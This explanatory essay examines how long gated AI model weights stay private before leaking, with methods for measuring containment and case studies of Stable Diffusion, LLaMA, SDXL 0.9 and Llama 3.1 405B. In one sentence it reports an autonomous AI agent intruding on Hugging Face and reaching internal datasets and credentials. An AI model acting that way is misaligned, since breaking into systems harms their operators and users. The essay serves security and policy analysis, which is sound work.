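# How long restricted AI model weights stay contained before they become public

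## What a gated release is and how its weights become public

In a gated release, an AI developer gives a trained model only to people or organisations it has approved. This is more open than keeping the model and offering it as an online service, as Anthropic does with Claude, but less open than posting it for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with models such as R1. Developers use gated releases when they want researchers to examine a model before its wider release, want to keep commercial users out, or worry that somebody will misuse it.

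The weakness of a gated release is that approved recipients get the weights as a file, which they can copy and pass on. Meta's language model LLaMA reached the message board 4chan a week after Meta offered it to researchers in 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019 and chose when to release the largest version. A developer that gates a model today would like to know which outcome to expect, and so how many days or months the weights will stay contained.

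### What the recipient holds

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which is very expensive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion weights. They take up about 750 gigabytes, according to Meta's download instructions, *Getting the models*, and fit on a single consumer hard drive. Running a model of that size takes much more equipment than storing it, but a person can pass on the weights without running the model.

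The other parts of a model matter less for containment than the weights. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that the code sets out the architecture, but someone who has only the code must still find training data and pay for computing. Someone who has both the code and the weights has the finished model. A developer can therefore publish its code for other scientists to evaluate and still keep the model to itself.

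According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. None of these controls work on a downloaded copy. Anyone with the file can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or pass it to someone else without the developer knowing.

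The remaining control is the licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that it offers much practical security once weights are public. Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use of its open models, but users allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A licence is probably easier to enforce when a release is gated, because the developer knows whom it approved, but suing a recipient cannot make leaked weights private again.

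### Hosted access, gated release and open release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels from fully closed to fully open, and treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can add to either hosting or downloading. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, so a provider that screens its customers can also cut one of them off. In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to people who pass its screening. In an open release, anyone can download the weights without screening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of open releases.

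A model can have both a hosted version and a gated one. Google DeepMind lets any user query a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but Carter and Butchello note that only users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because the developer can then neither withdraw access nor monitor use. That boundary is right for an open release but a little late for a gated one, where the developer loses control of each copy on delivery. After delivery, the developer still has some say over who else gets a copy. Containment time measures how long that lasts, from the first delivery of weights to approved recipients until anyone can download them.

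### The steps of a gated download

Many gated downloads run through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Its documentation page, *Gated models*, describes the procedure. The applicant logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and sends a request, which shares their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for details such as employer, country or intended use, or ask the applicant to tick a box promising noncommercial use. Approval can be automatic or manual. Once approved, the user downloads the files in the browser or with a script that uses a login token, and has a local copy from then on.

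Meta also runs its own gate. An applicant fills in a form, accepts the licence and receives an email with a download link, which expires after 24 hours or five downloads. Such a link carries its own authorisation, so anyone who has it can use it until it expires. Applicants can go through Hugging Face instead. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions, Meta then reviews their details for up to a few days and sends an approval email.

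Some gates of this kind don't contain the weights. Hugging Face approves requests automatically by default, so any user gets the files as soon as they share their details. Some developers want nothing stricter. Apertus 1.5, an open model released in October 2026, has a download gate that "records assent to the acceptable-use policy" (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026), and its Apache 2.0 licence allows recipients to pass the weights on. If everyone who clicks gets the file, the model is already public and its containment time is zero. Only gates where the developer decides who gets in matter for containment.

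Even then, the developer knows only some of the people who have access to the weights. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, so the developer can download a list with a name, an email address and a date for each request. The list leaves out colleagues who use the same server as an approved user. Other developers give weights to a whole company or laboratory, so one recipient can mean dozens of people who can copy the file. A count of recipients is nearly useless unless it is clear whether the recipients are people or organisations.

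Hugging Face also lets developers withdraw an approval at any time. Withdrawal blocks further downloads but does not delete the copy already on the recipient's machine.

Solaiman calls the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things within their own circles, and a developer cannot fully monitor who lends out a login or sends the weights to a friend. Gates still put a barrier in the way of sharing, so Solaiman does not dismiss them as useless. This assessment seems right. Once recipients have the weights, containment depends on their good conduct, which may last a long time or fail in the first week.

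### Why one public copy is enough

A copy of a weights file works as well as the original, and anyone who downloads it can share it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the toxicity testing that Microsoft required. Several people had already downloaded it. About a week after the release, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that the model was all over the internet. WizardLM 2 was released openly, without a gate, so its spread was not a leak. But a developer whose gated weights appear on a public site also can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded, and may have less warning.

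To undo the posting, the developer would have to remove every copy, including those on private drives, because anyone with a surviving copy could post the model again. After the LLaMA leak, users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Carter and Butchello conclude that once a developer has openly shared all the parts of a model, some version of it will probably always be available. Takedowns may still be worthwhile, because they make a model harder to find and may deter companies that care about the licence. But they do not restore containment, so containment ends on the date of the first public posting.

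### The routes to public availability

Gated weights can become public through a recipient, a hosting partner, a thief or the developer itself. A leak is public posting without the developer's permission, which excludes the developer's own release and private transfers between researchers.

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, became public through an early-access customer. It appeared online in early 2024 under the name Miqu-1-70B, and people speculated that Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of the customer had released it, as The Decoder reported in *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. One person with access could release the model without any decision by the customer as a company. The file was a compressed version of an old model and carried a watermark,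 which can help a developer recognise its own model after a leak but did not stop the employee from posting it.

Hosting partners pose a somewhat different risk. A cloud company needs a model's files in advance to offer it on launch day, so outsiders hold the weights just when public curiosity is highest. Llama 3.1 405B may have leaked this way. It appeared on 4chan in July 2024, about a day before Meta released it, and the archived links pointed to some 764 gigabytes of files, close to the size Meta gives for the model. Accounts of the leak's origin conflict. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, pointed to a Hugging Face repository whose owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. AIGC Open Community, in *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B Leaked, Available for Download, Performance Surpasses GPT-4o!*, wondered whether Meta had leaked it on purpose.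 Both are blog posts from the time of the leak, and neither establishes how it happened.

Theft is harder to fit into a record of containment times. Zhang lists protecting the weights against theft among the measures developers can take, and an intruder might also target a site that stores gated files for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system that reached some internal datasets and credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. But a theft ends containment only if the thief posts the weights. A thief who wants an advantage over others has good reason to keep the file private, and the developer may never find out. So a long containment time means that the public could not download the model, but unapproved people may still have had it.

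A developer ends containment when it releases the weights publicly, which it often planned to do from the start. Hugging Face describes early access to research models before a wider release as a common use of its gates. Such a release is little evidence of how leak-prone the gate was. It shows that nobody posted the weights before that date, but not whether someone would have leaked them in the following month if the gate had stayed in place.

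Finally, another developer may publish a substitute, a different model that does the same job well enough for a given purpose. The gated weights remain contained, but containment matters less because people who wanted the model for that purpose no longer need it. According to estimates that Zhang cites, open models trail the best closed models by months, so developers of general-purpose models should expect substitutes. Specialised models may be harder to replace. Carter and Butchello point out that data are a key bottleneck for biological tools, and that a tool trained on new experimental results may have capabilities that no other tool has.

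### Proposals that still rely on verified downloads

Policy writers still support gated releases. In a January 2026 report, Carter and Butchello divide biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Their example of the highest level is a model that its developers trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on different variants. Even at that level, they would give the full model, including its weights, to identifiable and legitimate users with a specific project that requires it.

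For such users, they suggest that the developer confirm the applicant's identity by video call or government identification, look at publications, ask for funding documents and perhaps contact a colleague who knows the project. At the two highest levels, the licence should forbid further sharing, and the developer could ask for a signature instead of a click. Carter and Butchello also mention a technical alternative, in which the user works with the weights inside a protected system that prevents downloading. They treat hosted access as safer. From the second level up, a user who asks only for hosted access faces the checks that a user of the full model would face one level lower.

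In a July 2025 report, republished as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues make a similar recommendation for general-purpose models. For frontier models that exceed defined safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, they propose verified-access programmes that let only credentialed researchers download the weights. They cite as precedents dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give vetted researchers access to sensitive biomedical data. For research that does not need the raw weights, they suggest sandboxes where people can experiment with a model without downloading it.

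NTI announced in February 2026 that it would next define risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. If the platform distributes weights at the top tier, its safety will depend on how long every approved user keeps a signed promise.

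## How to measure containment time, with Stable Diffusion as the example

Stable Diffusion is a model that turns a text description into an image. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led the work, and the startup Stability AI released the model. Before the public release, more than 10,000 testers used a hosted version and just over a thousand researchers received the weights. Stability AI let everyone download the weights on 22 August 2022, but somebody had already posted them on 4chan.

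Published accounts differ on how long Stable Diffusion's weights stayed contained. Solaiman counts 12 days from the first hosted release to the leak. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* is dated 17 August, a week after Stability AI opened the weights to researchers. Both could be right, because the two counts may start from different dates. A five-day error matters much more for a model that leaks within a fortnight than for one that stays contained for a year.

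### When the clock starts

Containment time could start when the developer announces the gated release, when outsiders first use the model on the developer's servers, or when the first recipient gets the weights.

An announcement is public, so it is easier to date than the other events, but it can come long before any weights are delivered. If a developer announced a programme and then spent a month checking applicants, that month would count as containment time even though no outsider had anything to leak.

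First hosted use is a reasonable starting point for a study of demand, because people want the file more once they have seen what the model can do. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says the testers made 1.7 million images a day. But they used the model through a bot on the chat service Discord, so they had no weights to pass on. A participant in a Hugging Face discussion, *Discord (or similar) for researchers using stable diffusion?*, said that, to their knowledge, the testers and the researchers were mostly different people. Counting the testers as recipients would overstate the number of recipients about tenfold and spoil any comparison by recipient-days.

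The best starting point for measuring containment time is the date the developer first delivers the weights to someone outside, because from then on an outsider can post the file. The developer may never publish that date, though. For example, the Mistral model that leaked as Miqu has no known start date.

The date when researchers first got Stable Diffusion's weights is fairly firm, probably 10 or 11 August 2022. RepositoryStats' *CompVis / stable-diffusion* lists 10 August as the creation date of the model's code repository. Kirn (2022), in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, reported that day that the developers had opened the model to academic researchers, and the news site ActuIA also dates the offer to about 1,000 researchers to 10 August. On 11 August, Patrick Esser of Runway, one of the two lead researchers, wrote that the weights were available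 on request. His post appears in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). A week later, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had got access "last week".

The true start may be a little earlier. Hugging Face stored the gated files, so it must have received them before any researcher could download them. On 7 August, a user named Xander Steenbrugge also posted a video made by fixing the model's starting noise and moving gradually between the numbers that encode two descriptions. A chat bot doesn't normally give that much control, so Steenbrugge may already have had the weights. An early copy given to a hosting company or a friend counts as the start, but copies shared among Runway, LMU Munich and Stability AI don't, because together they were the developer.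 Dates for outside copies are hard to find, so a start date taken from an announcement is likely to be a few days late, which makes the containment time look a few days too short.

Containment time has no start date if an intruder takes a model from the developer's own servers before the developer has given it to anyone. Such a theft is evidence about the developer's computer security, not about how recipients behave, so it does not belong in a record of containment times. A theft from a recipient belongs in the record because the developer chose to send the file to that recipient.

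### When the clock stops

The end of containment is easiest to date by the official release. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) gives 22 August for Stable Diffusion, and the open licence in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) bears the same date. But if the weights have already leaked, the official release date reflects the developer's schedule, not how long the weights stayed contained. Stability AI had promised a public release "soon" in the notice that opened the weights to researchers, and would presumably have kept to that plan with or without a leak.

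Press confirmation means that a journalist has looked into the matter, but it can come late. ETCentric's article of 18 August expected a public release in the coming weeks, and The Decoder's update of 21 August said the model should be out within days. Neither mentioned a leak. ActuIA did, but in an article about the official release. A researcher who relied on these three would date the leak to 22 August or later, and might classify Stable Diffusion as a model that never leaked.

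The first public link comes sooner and usually has a time stamp. Threads on 4chan expire, so a researcher needs an outside archive to find one. Know Your Meme's *Stable Diffusion* cites archived 4chan threads, but the daily threads it describes began in late August. A link can also lead to a hoax, a virus or an incomplete file. Even approved researchers had trouble with the real files. In the thread *How to get the weights!*, the Hugging Face user cjlovering reported following the link in the approval email but not seeing how to get the weights. Another person in the thread expected a single file and found a set of folders. Someone with the same expectation could easily mistake a leaked copy for a fake.

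The clock should stop on the day the first working public copy was posted, even if other people took several days to confirm it was genuine. Confirmation was easy for Stable Diffusion because the file was only about 4.2 gigabytes, by Willison's account, and ran on a consumer graphics card. The 764 gigabytes that appeared under the name Llama 3.1 405B were much harder to test.

A takedown does not change the date of the leak. If the first working copy disappears after a day and a second appears a month later, the leak still dates from the day the first appeared.

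Developers also tend to release a slightly different model from the one they gated. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4, while researchers had received versions up to 1.3. The two are closely related, because the developers made both by training version 1.2 further, for 195,000 steps in one case and 225,000 in the other. Esser's release notes list the older versions next to the new one under the open licence, so 22 August is the official release date for both. If a developer withholds the gated version and publishes a weaker one, that release should not end the gated version's measured containment time.

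People can also disagree about whether a public posting was a leak. When Runway later published version 1.5, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to the discussion thread *Report: Legal issue(s)*. Anyone could download the file from the day Runway posted it, whichever company had the right to release it. A dispute like this therefore doesn't change the containment time, only whether the case is counted as a leak.

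### The result for Stable Diffusion

The posting on 4chan was clearly a leak, because the research licence, which Esser replaced on 22 August, forbade recipients to distribute the weights "directly or indirectly" without the developers' consent. The date of the posting is much less clear.

The only calendar date available for the leak is 17 August, from Incident 314 in the AI Incident Database. That incident concerns people on 4chan who used the model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, so the date may refer to the images rather than the leak. The entry links to only one press report, a TechCrunch article that describes how quickly people took up the model "in its first week", and an editor may have inferred the day from that phrase. One of the database's guides lets annotators estimate an incident's year and month when the sources give no precise date.

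Whether Solaiman's 12 days fits a leak on 17 August depends on when the count starts. Twelve days before 17 August is 5 August, and hosted testing may well have begun about then, because Stability AI already had its 10,000 testers when it opened the weights to researchers. If Solaiman counted from the start of hosted testing, the two sources agree. But Solaiman may have counted from 10 August, which would put the leak on 22 August, the day of the official release. The sources would then conflict, because the leak came before the release.

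| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First hosted use, before 10 August | Leak | 12, by Solaiman's count |
| Weights open to researchers, 10 August | Leak, if on 17 August | 7 |
| Esser's notice, 11 August | Leak, if on 17 August | 6 |
| Weights open to researchers, 10 August | Official release, 22 August | 12 |

By the recommended measure, Stable Diffusion stayed contained for about a week. The upper limit of 12 days after the research release is more certain, because it relies only on the two well-documented dates on either side of the leak. An archived copy of the original 4chan post would establish the exact date.

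The number 12 appears twice in the table, once as the time until the leak and once as the length of the developer's own waiting period. A reader might mistakenly take one figure as confirmation of the other, so a record of containment times should give the start and end events beside every number.

### Models that have not leaked

Stable Diffusion's containment period has a start and an end, though the end is imprecise. For a gated model that nobody has leaked yet, we know only that containment has lasted at least until today. Statisticians call such a case censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive.

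The four models in this table are invented.

| Model | What happened | Time from first delivery to a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leaked on day 6 | 6 days |
| B | Not on any public site on day 10, on one by day 20 | 10 to 20 days |
| C | The developer released it to everyone on day 90 | More than 90 days |
| D | Still contained on day 300 | More than 300 days |

Model B is censored because its leak date is known only to within a range, as with Stable Diffusion. Model D is censored because it has not leaked. Model C's containment time is exactly 90 days, but its time to a leak is known only to exceed 90 days, so C is also censored in a study of leaks.

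Averaging only the models that leaked, with day 15 for B, gives (6 + 15) / 2, or 10.5 days, even though C and D both lasted many times longer. Counting each model only for the time it certainly stayed contained gives (6 + 10 + 90 + 300) / 4, or 101.5 days. That is a minimum, because C and D would have stayed contained for longer. Leaving out the censored cases therefore makes the average at least about ten times too short.

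This bias makes the average containment time too low when the record covers only a short period, because the slower leaks haven't happened yet. A model that will take three years to leak, for example, can't be included in the average until those three years have passed.

One remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medicine, which estimates the share of models still contained after each day. The share starts at 100%. A leaks on day 6, which removes one model in four and leaves 75%. B leaks around day 15, when three models remain, so the share falls by a third, to 50%. C drops out of the count on day 90, but it did not leak, so the share does not fall. D is still contained on day 300, and the estimate is still 50%. The method uses each model for as long as anyone observed it. It cannot give the average time to a leak in this example, because nobody knows whether or when D will leak.

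Another remedy is to divide the number of leaks by the total time under observation. Two leaks in 411 days (6 + 15 + 90 + 300) is a rate of about 0.5% a day, or one leak per 205 days of restricted access. That is 20 times the figure from the leaked models alone. The calculation assumes that a model is as likely to leak on day 200 as on day 2. If weights tend to leak early or not at all, the rate will be too low for the first weeks and too high afterwards.

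Both methods also assume that C was no more likely to leak than the other models when its developer opened it. This could easily be false, because a developer might hear that the file is circulating privately and publish it before someone else does. C would then have been about to leak, and treating it like the other models would make gates look safer than they are. Stability AI, at least, had already announced its plan to release the weights when they leaked.

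A short gate also limits what we can learn from a case. Stable Diffusion's gate lasted 12 days, so any leak had to happen within that time. If no one had leaked the weights, the case would have been censored at day 12 and would provide no evidence about the second month. A record with many short gates will contain many short leak times for this reason alone, however careful the recipients were.

### Cases that never reach the list

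These methods only help with documented cases. Journalists report leaks, but few will write about a model that stayed contained, even if a thousand researchers had the weights. A search for leaks will therefore find models like A and B but miss most models like C and D.

A search for leaks would miss models that stayed contained. *Import AI 300* (Clark, 2022), a newsletter issue published on the day of Stable Diffusion's official release, described two models whose weights people could get by applying, Stable Diffusion and Tsinghua University's language model GLM-130B. Applicants for GLM-130B had to promise not to use it to undermine China's national security. A search for leaks would find Stable Diffusion, but it would find GLM-130B only if that model had also leaked.

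The total number of gated releases is therefore unknown, so the share that leak is also unknown. Five known leaks would be alarming out of ten gated releases but fairly reassuring out of two hundred, and a search for leaks would find the same five in either case. Counting the releases is hard because a laboratory that emails its weights to three colleagues has also made a gated release, and may never mention it publicly.

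Some leaks also go unnoticed, which makes containment look better than it is. The Stable Diffusion leak almost did. The AI Incident Database links it to one press report, and the official release soon gave everyone a better version. A leak of a model that fewer people wanted might not be reported at all. This error is probably smaller than the other one, because people who post weights publicly usually want others to find them, while recipients who keep weights private have no reason to say so.

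A better list would start from announcements of gated releases, collected before anyone knew how they would turn out. Old issues of newsletters such as Clark's are one possible source. Someone would then have to follow each model forward and record when it leaked, when its developer released it openly, or, if neither happened, the last date it was still contained. This list would include GLM-130B as well as Stable Diffusion, whatever happened to GLM-130B. It would still miss a laboratory that shares weights privately with three colleagues, and small releases like that may well stay contained longest.

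## Releases that leaked within days or weeks

Besides Stable Diffusion's leak, reporters and hobbyists documented three others well: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, Stability AI's SDXL 0.9 that July, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. LLaMA leaked through a download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. SDXL 0.9 probably came from an approved recipient too, but it isn't clear who. Llama 3.1 405B seems to have leaked from a server where it was stored before its release, and preventing that kind of leak requires different measures.

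### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights, and started taking applications for access to them. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta had good reason to expect interest, because in its own tests the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks.

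About a week later, somebody posted the LLaMA weights on 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, as does Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, which took much of its account from The Verge. CyberScoop dates it to "Friday", which was also 3 March. But Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 p.m. in India on Thursday, 2 March, and gives the poster's username as llamanon.

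Time zones alone don't explain the difference, because 9:45 p.m. on Thursday in India was 11:15 a.m. the same day in New York. But the magazine may have labeled the time zone wrong. If llamanon posted at 9:45 p.m. in New York, it was still Thursday there but already Friday in London. There may also have been two posts. The magazine describes a torrent with only the 7-billion and 65-billion models, and a fuller one may have followed on Friday. An archived copy of the thread would settle the date. Without one, 3 March is the better choice, because two newsrooms seem to have reached it separately and it is off by a day at most.

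LLaMA stayed contained for six or seven days, counting from 24 February. The actual time was probably shorter, because Meta had to approve an application before it sent anyone a link. If the first copy went out on 27 February, containment lasted three or four days.

#### How the copy got out

The leaker used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers instead of from a central server. The torrent also included a script containing the personal download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant.

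Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, came across a link for downloading LLaMA directly from Meta by accident. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023), he explained that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours and he didn't want to wait. He looked through the files that had already arrived and tried the link, which still worked. He was soon downloading the model from Meta, and he told others how to do the same.

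The timings come from *llama-dl* (shawwn), the page where Presser published a script for fetching the files. At the speed the torrent had reached by 4 March, downloading all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, took about six hours. An earlier version of *llama-dl* records that downloading them from Meta's own link took 19 minutes.

Meta closed the link within two hours of Presser's announcement. Presser spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service. Most such services charge per gigabyte downloaded, which would have cost him thousands of dollars for a popular model, but this one did not charge for downloads. He then pointed his script at the new copy, from which the full set took 98 minutes to download.

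Cutting off the link, the one technical control Meta still had, delayed downloaders by about an hour and a half. The torrent stayed available throughout. The expiry limits on Meta's current links would have kept most strangers from using this one, but they would not have stopped the leak, because the leaker had already downloaded the files.

The link also gave Meta a way to trace the leak, since Analytics India Magazine reported that it contained an identifier unique to the applicant. Presser thought Meta only had to check the link against its list of sent links to identify the applicant. The applicant may not have made the torrent, however, since a friend or colleague could have used the same link. A personal link only deters people who realise they can be traced through it, and Presser believed the leaker had included it by mistake.

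#### Who held the weights

Press accounts of the leak don't give the number of applicants Meta had approved, and two US senators were still asking for it in June. Without that number, nobody can calculate LLaMA's recipient-days or tell whether the leaker was one of fifty people or five thousand.

Meta may have approved access to LLaMA for people outside a handful of well-known laboratories. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built from the 13-billion-parameter model. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, and nothing links him to the leak. If his account is accurate, Meta's approved recipients included at least one user of the site where the weights appeared.

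Many more people spread the files than first posted them, and at least some of them thought they were doing good. Presser wanted individual programmers to have the tools that professional researchers have. He compared the alarm over LLaMA to the alarm over GPT-2 four years earlier, which he thought had proved unfounded. He also accepted that such models might become dangerous within ten years. When asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, he said, "No, but we're not there yet." Fewer people might volunteer to host a model that frightened people like Presser. That would slow its spread but wouldn't prevent the first posting, which takes only one person.

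#### What Meta did

Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the leaked files were genuine or where they came from. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared them with the official version and confirmed that they matched. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies, calling them "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the model from a mirror, and GitHub removed the script the next day. By then the weights had been public for more than two weeks.

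Computing reported that Meta would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers after the leak. A company spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that Meta still believed its strategy let it "balance responsibility and openness".

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, thought the leak left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". It was still fairly closed to the general public, he told CyberScoop, but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". He had a point, because after a leak, access restrictions only hold back people who respect them. Researchers at Stanford had trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions, and they withheld its weights while they talked to Meta, even though anyone willing to ignore the licence could already get the original. Stella Biderman, who ran the research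 group EleutherAI, told The Verge she worried that leaks like this one would make companies less willing to share models with academics.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June in a letter published by Hawley's office as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They called the protections around LLaMA "seemingly minimal" and wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably". They asked Meta to explain by 15 June how it had assessed the risk of a leak, how it had chosen and vetted the researchers, how many it had approved, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers.

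Calling the LLaMA leak predictable is a little unfair to Meta. Stable Diffusion had leaked under similar access restrictions six months earlier, but Meta's own OPT-175B, offered to researchers in 2022, had not. The senators' question about hosted access is harder to answer. Researchers could have tested LLaMA for bias and false statements, two of the problems Meta said it wanted them to study, without having the weights. They would have needed the weights to retrain the model or examine its inner workings.

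### SDXL 0.9

In June 2023, ten months after the first Stable Diffusion leaked, Stability AI again restricted access to a model's weights. The new image model, SDXL 0.9, was larger than the first, with 3.5 billion weights in its base model and 6.6 billion in the full system, which used a second model to add fine detail. The public could use a hosted version on ClipDrop, but researchers who wanted the weights had to apply through Hugging Face, logged in with an academic email address. The licence allowed research only. Stability AI planned to collect feedback for a few weeks and then release version 1.0 to everybody in mid-July.

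Stability AI's notice opening applications is dated 22 June, which is the best available start date for measuring how long the weights stayed contained. The true start could be later, because approvals may have taken a few days, as with LLaMA. It could also be earlier, because researchers were not the only recipients and some people may have had the files before then. Civitai (2023), a site where hobbyists share image models, noted in its guide to SDXL that a number of testers and "community creators" had early access. The makers of another image model, replying to JohnCe on Hugging Face in *This repository is publicly accessible, but you have to accept the conditions*, explained that they had built it on SDXL 0.9 with Stability AI's permission and would publish it on 18 July. An academic email address was therefore only one way to get the weights, and it was an easy requirement to meet,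 since millions of students have one.

SDXL 0.9 stayed contained for about 13 days before it leaked, around 5 July. Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month*, a newsletter for people who make images with AI, reported that the model had leaked "one day ago". The same issue mentions that a New York City law on bias in hiring software took effect "yesterday". The city began enforcing that law on 5 July, so the issue dates from 6 July and the leak from 5 July. "One day ago" is imprecise, and the model could have leaked on 4 July. It can't have leaked much later than 5 July, because Civitai's guide, first published on 7 July, described the model as already on torrent sites.

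Aituts gives the size of the leaked files as 91.3 gigabytes. That is oddly large, because 6.6 billion weights take up only about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each, so the download probably included several versions of the same models. Running the model took much less memory than the download's size suggests. Stability AI had designed it for an ordinary gaming computer with at least 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

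It was harder to be sure that a copy of SDXL was genuine. Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under the model's name, and both Civitai and Aituts told readers to avoid files in the older "ckpt" format, which can hide harmful code. The most popular program for running Stable Diffusion also didn't work with SDXL yet. According to Aituts, many users said they didn't mind waiting a week for the official release.

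#### How Stability AI reacted

Stability AI's staff took the leak fairly lightly, at least in public. Joe Penna, who worked on the model, joined a Reddit thread about it and asked, "Am I proud of y'all, or... opposite of proud?" Someone else in the thread called leaking the model instead of releasing it a "beautiful tradition".

Stability AI tried to limit the copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee posting as multimodalart told one user that Stability AI had complained about leaked files in the user's repository and that Hugging Face would make the repository private. The user deleted the SDXL folder. Civitai also had a copy on its servers but kept it private until Stability AI gave permission.

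By 9 July, according to Civitai, anyone could download SDXL 0.9 from Hugging Face without applying, although Civitai found no announcement from Stability AI. By 11 July the application form was back, but every application succeeded, so in practice Stability AI had opened the model four days after the leak. It may have decided that the form now only inconvenienced honest researchers, or it may have made a mistake with the settings on 9 July and partly corrected it two days later.

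The leak doesn't seem to have sped up the release of the finished model. Stability AI had planned to release version 1.0 on 18 July but released it eight days late. By then people had been using 0.9 for three weeks, so the new version had to compete with it. Penna asked Reddit users to tell anyone who preferred the old version that 1.0 "was designed to be easier to finetune".

It remains unclear how the copy got out. The leaker could have been a researcher, a tester, a creator working on their own model, or someone who borrowed a login from one of them. The academic check failed if a researcher posted the weights, but not if a tester did, because testers got access by a different route.

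### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta made Llama 3.1 available for anyone to download on 23 July 2024. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, had appeared on 4chan the day before. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter issue from the day of the release, reported that the model had "accidentally" appeared in a Hugging Face repository and that the files totaled almost 820 gigabytes.

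The archived 4chan links gave the size as 764 gigabytes, which matches the 820 figure because some software counts a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion. The size is also about right for the real model, whose 405 billion weights need 810 billion bytes at two bytes each, leaving a little over for supporting files. A matching size doesn't prove that the files were genuine, and few people had enough memory to test them by running them, a problem GenAI360 joked about.

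GenAI360's account fits the theory that somebody left a repository public by mistake. But it could be repeating the same rumour, so it adds little to the conflicting stories about where the copy came from. Meta went ahead with the release the next day.

Nobody has published the date when Meta first gave the files to Hugging Face or any other outside company, so the containment time is unknown. The files leaked one day before the official release, but by then they could have been on a partner's server for two days or for a month.

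#### Why a leak before launch is different

Researchers keep their copies indefinitely, so one of them could post the weights in the first week or the third year. Hosting partners, which get the files before a launch, have little to gain from a leak because they have contracts and want the developer's business. But their staff are preparing to make the files public, and one wrong setting can publish them early. This risk lasts only until the files are released, and it exists even if the developer never approves any researchers.

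The remedies also differ. Developers can guard against accidentally public repositories by uploading the files as late as possible, checking from an outside account that nobody can see them, or sending them encrypted and releasing the key on launch day. Stricter vetting of applicants would not have prevented a leak from a repository that someone forgot to make private.

Meta lost about a day of secrecy, which was close to harmless because it was about to release the model. The same slip would be far worse for a developer that never means to publish its weights. Such a developer might let a cloud company host its model for paying customers. The cloud company would then have the weights, even if the developer thinks of this as hosted access because no customer receives them. A setting that exposed the weights for an hour could end containment permanently.

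For the same reason, Llama 3.1 405B shouldn't count towards an estimate of how often approved researchers leak weights. It should still be included in a record of all the ways gated weights become public, with its start date marked as unknown.

### The dates side by side

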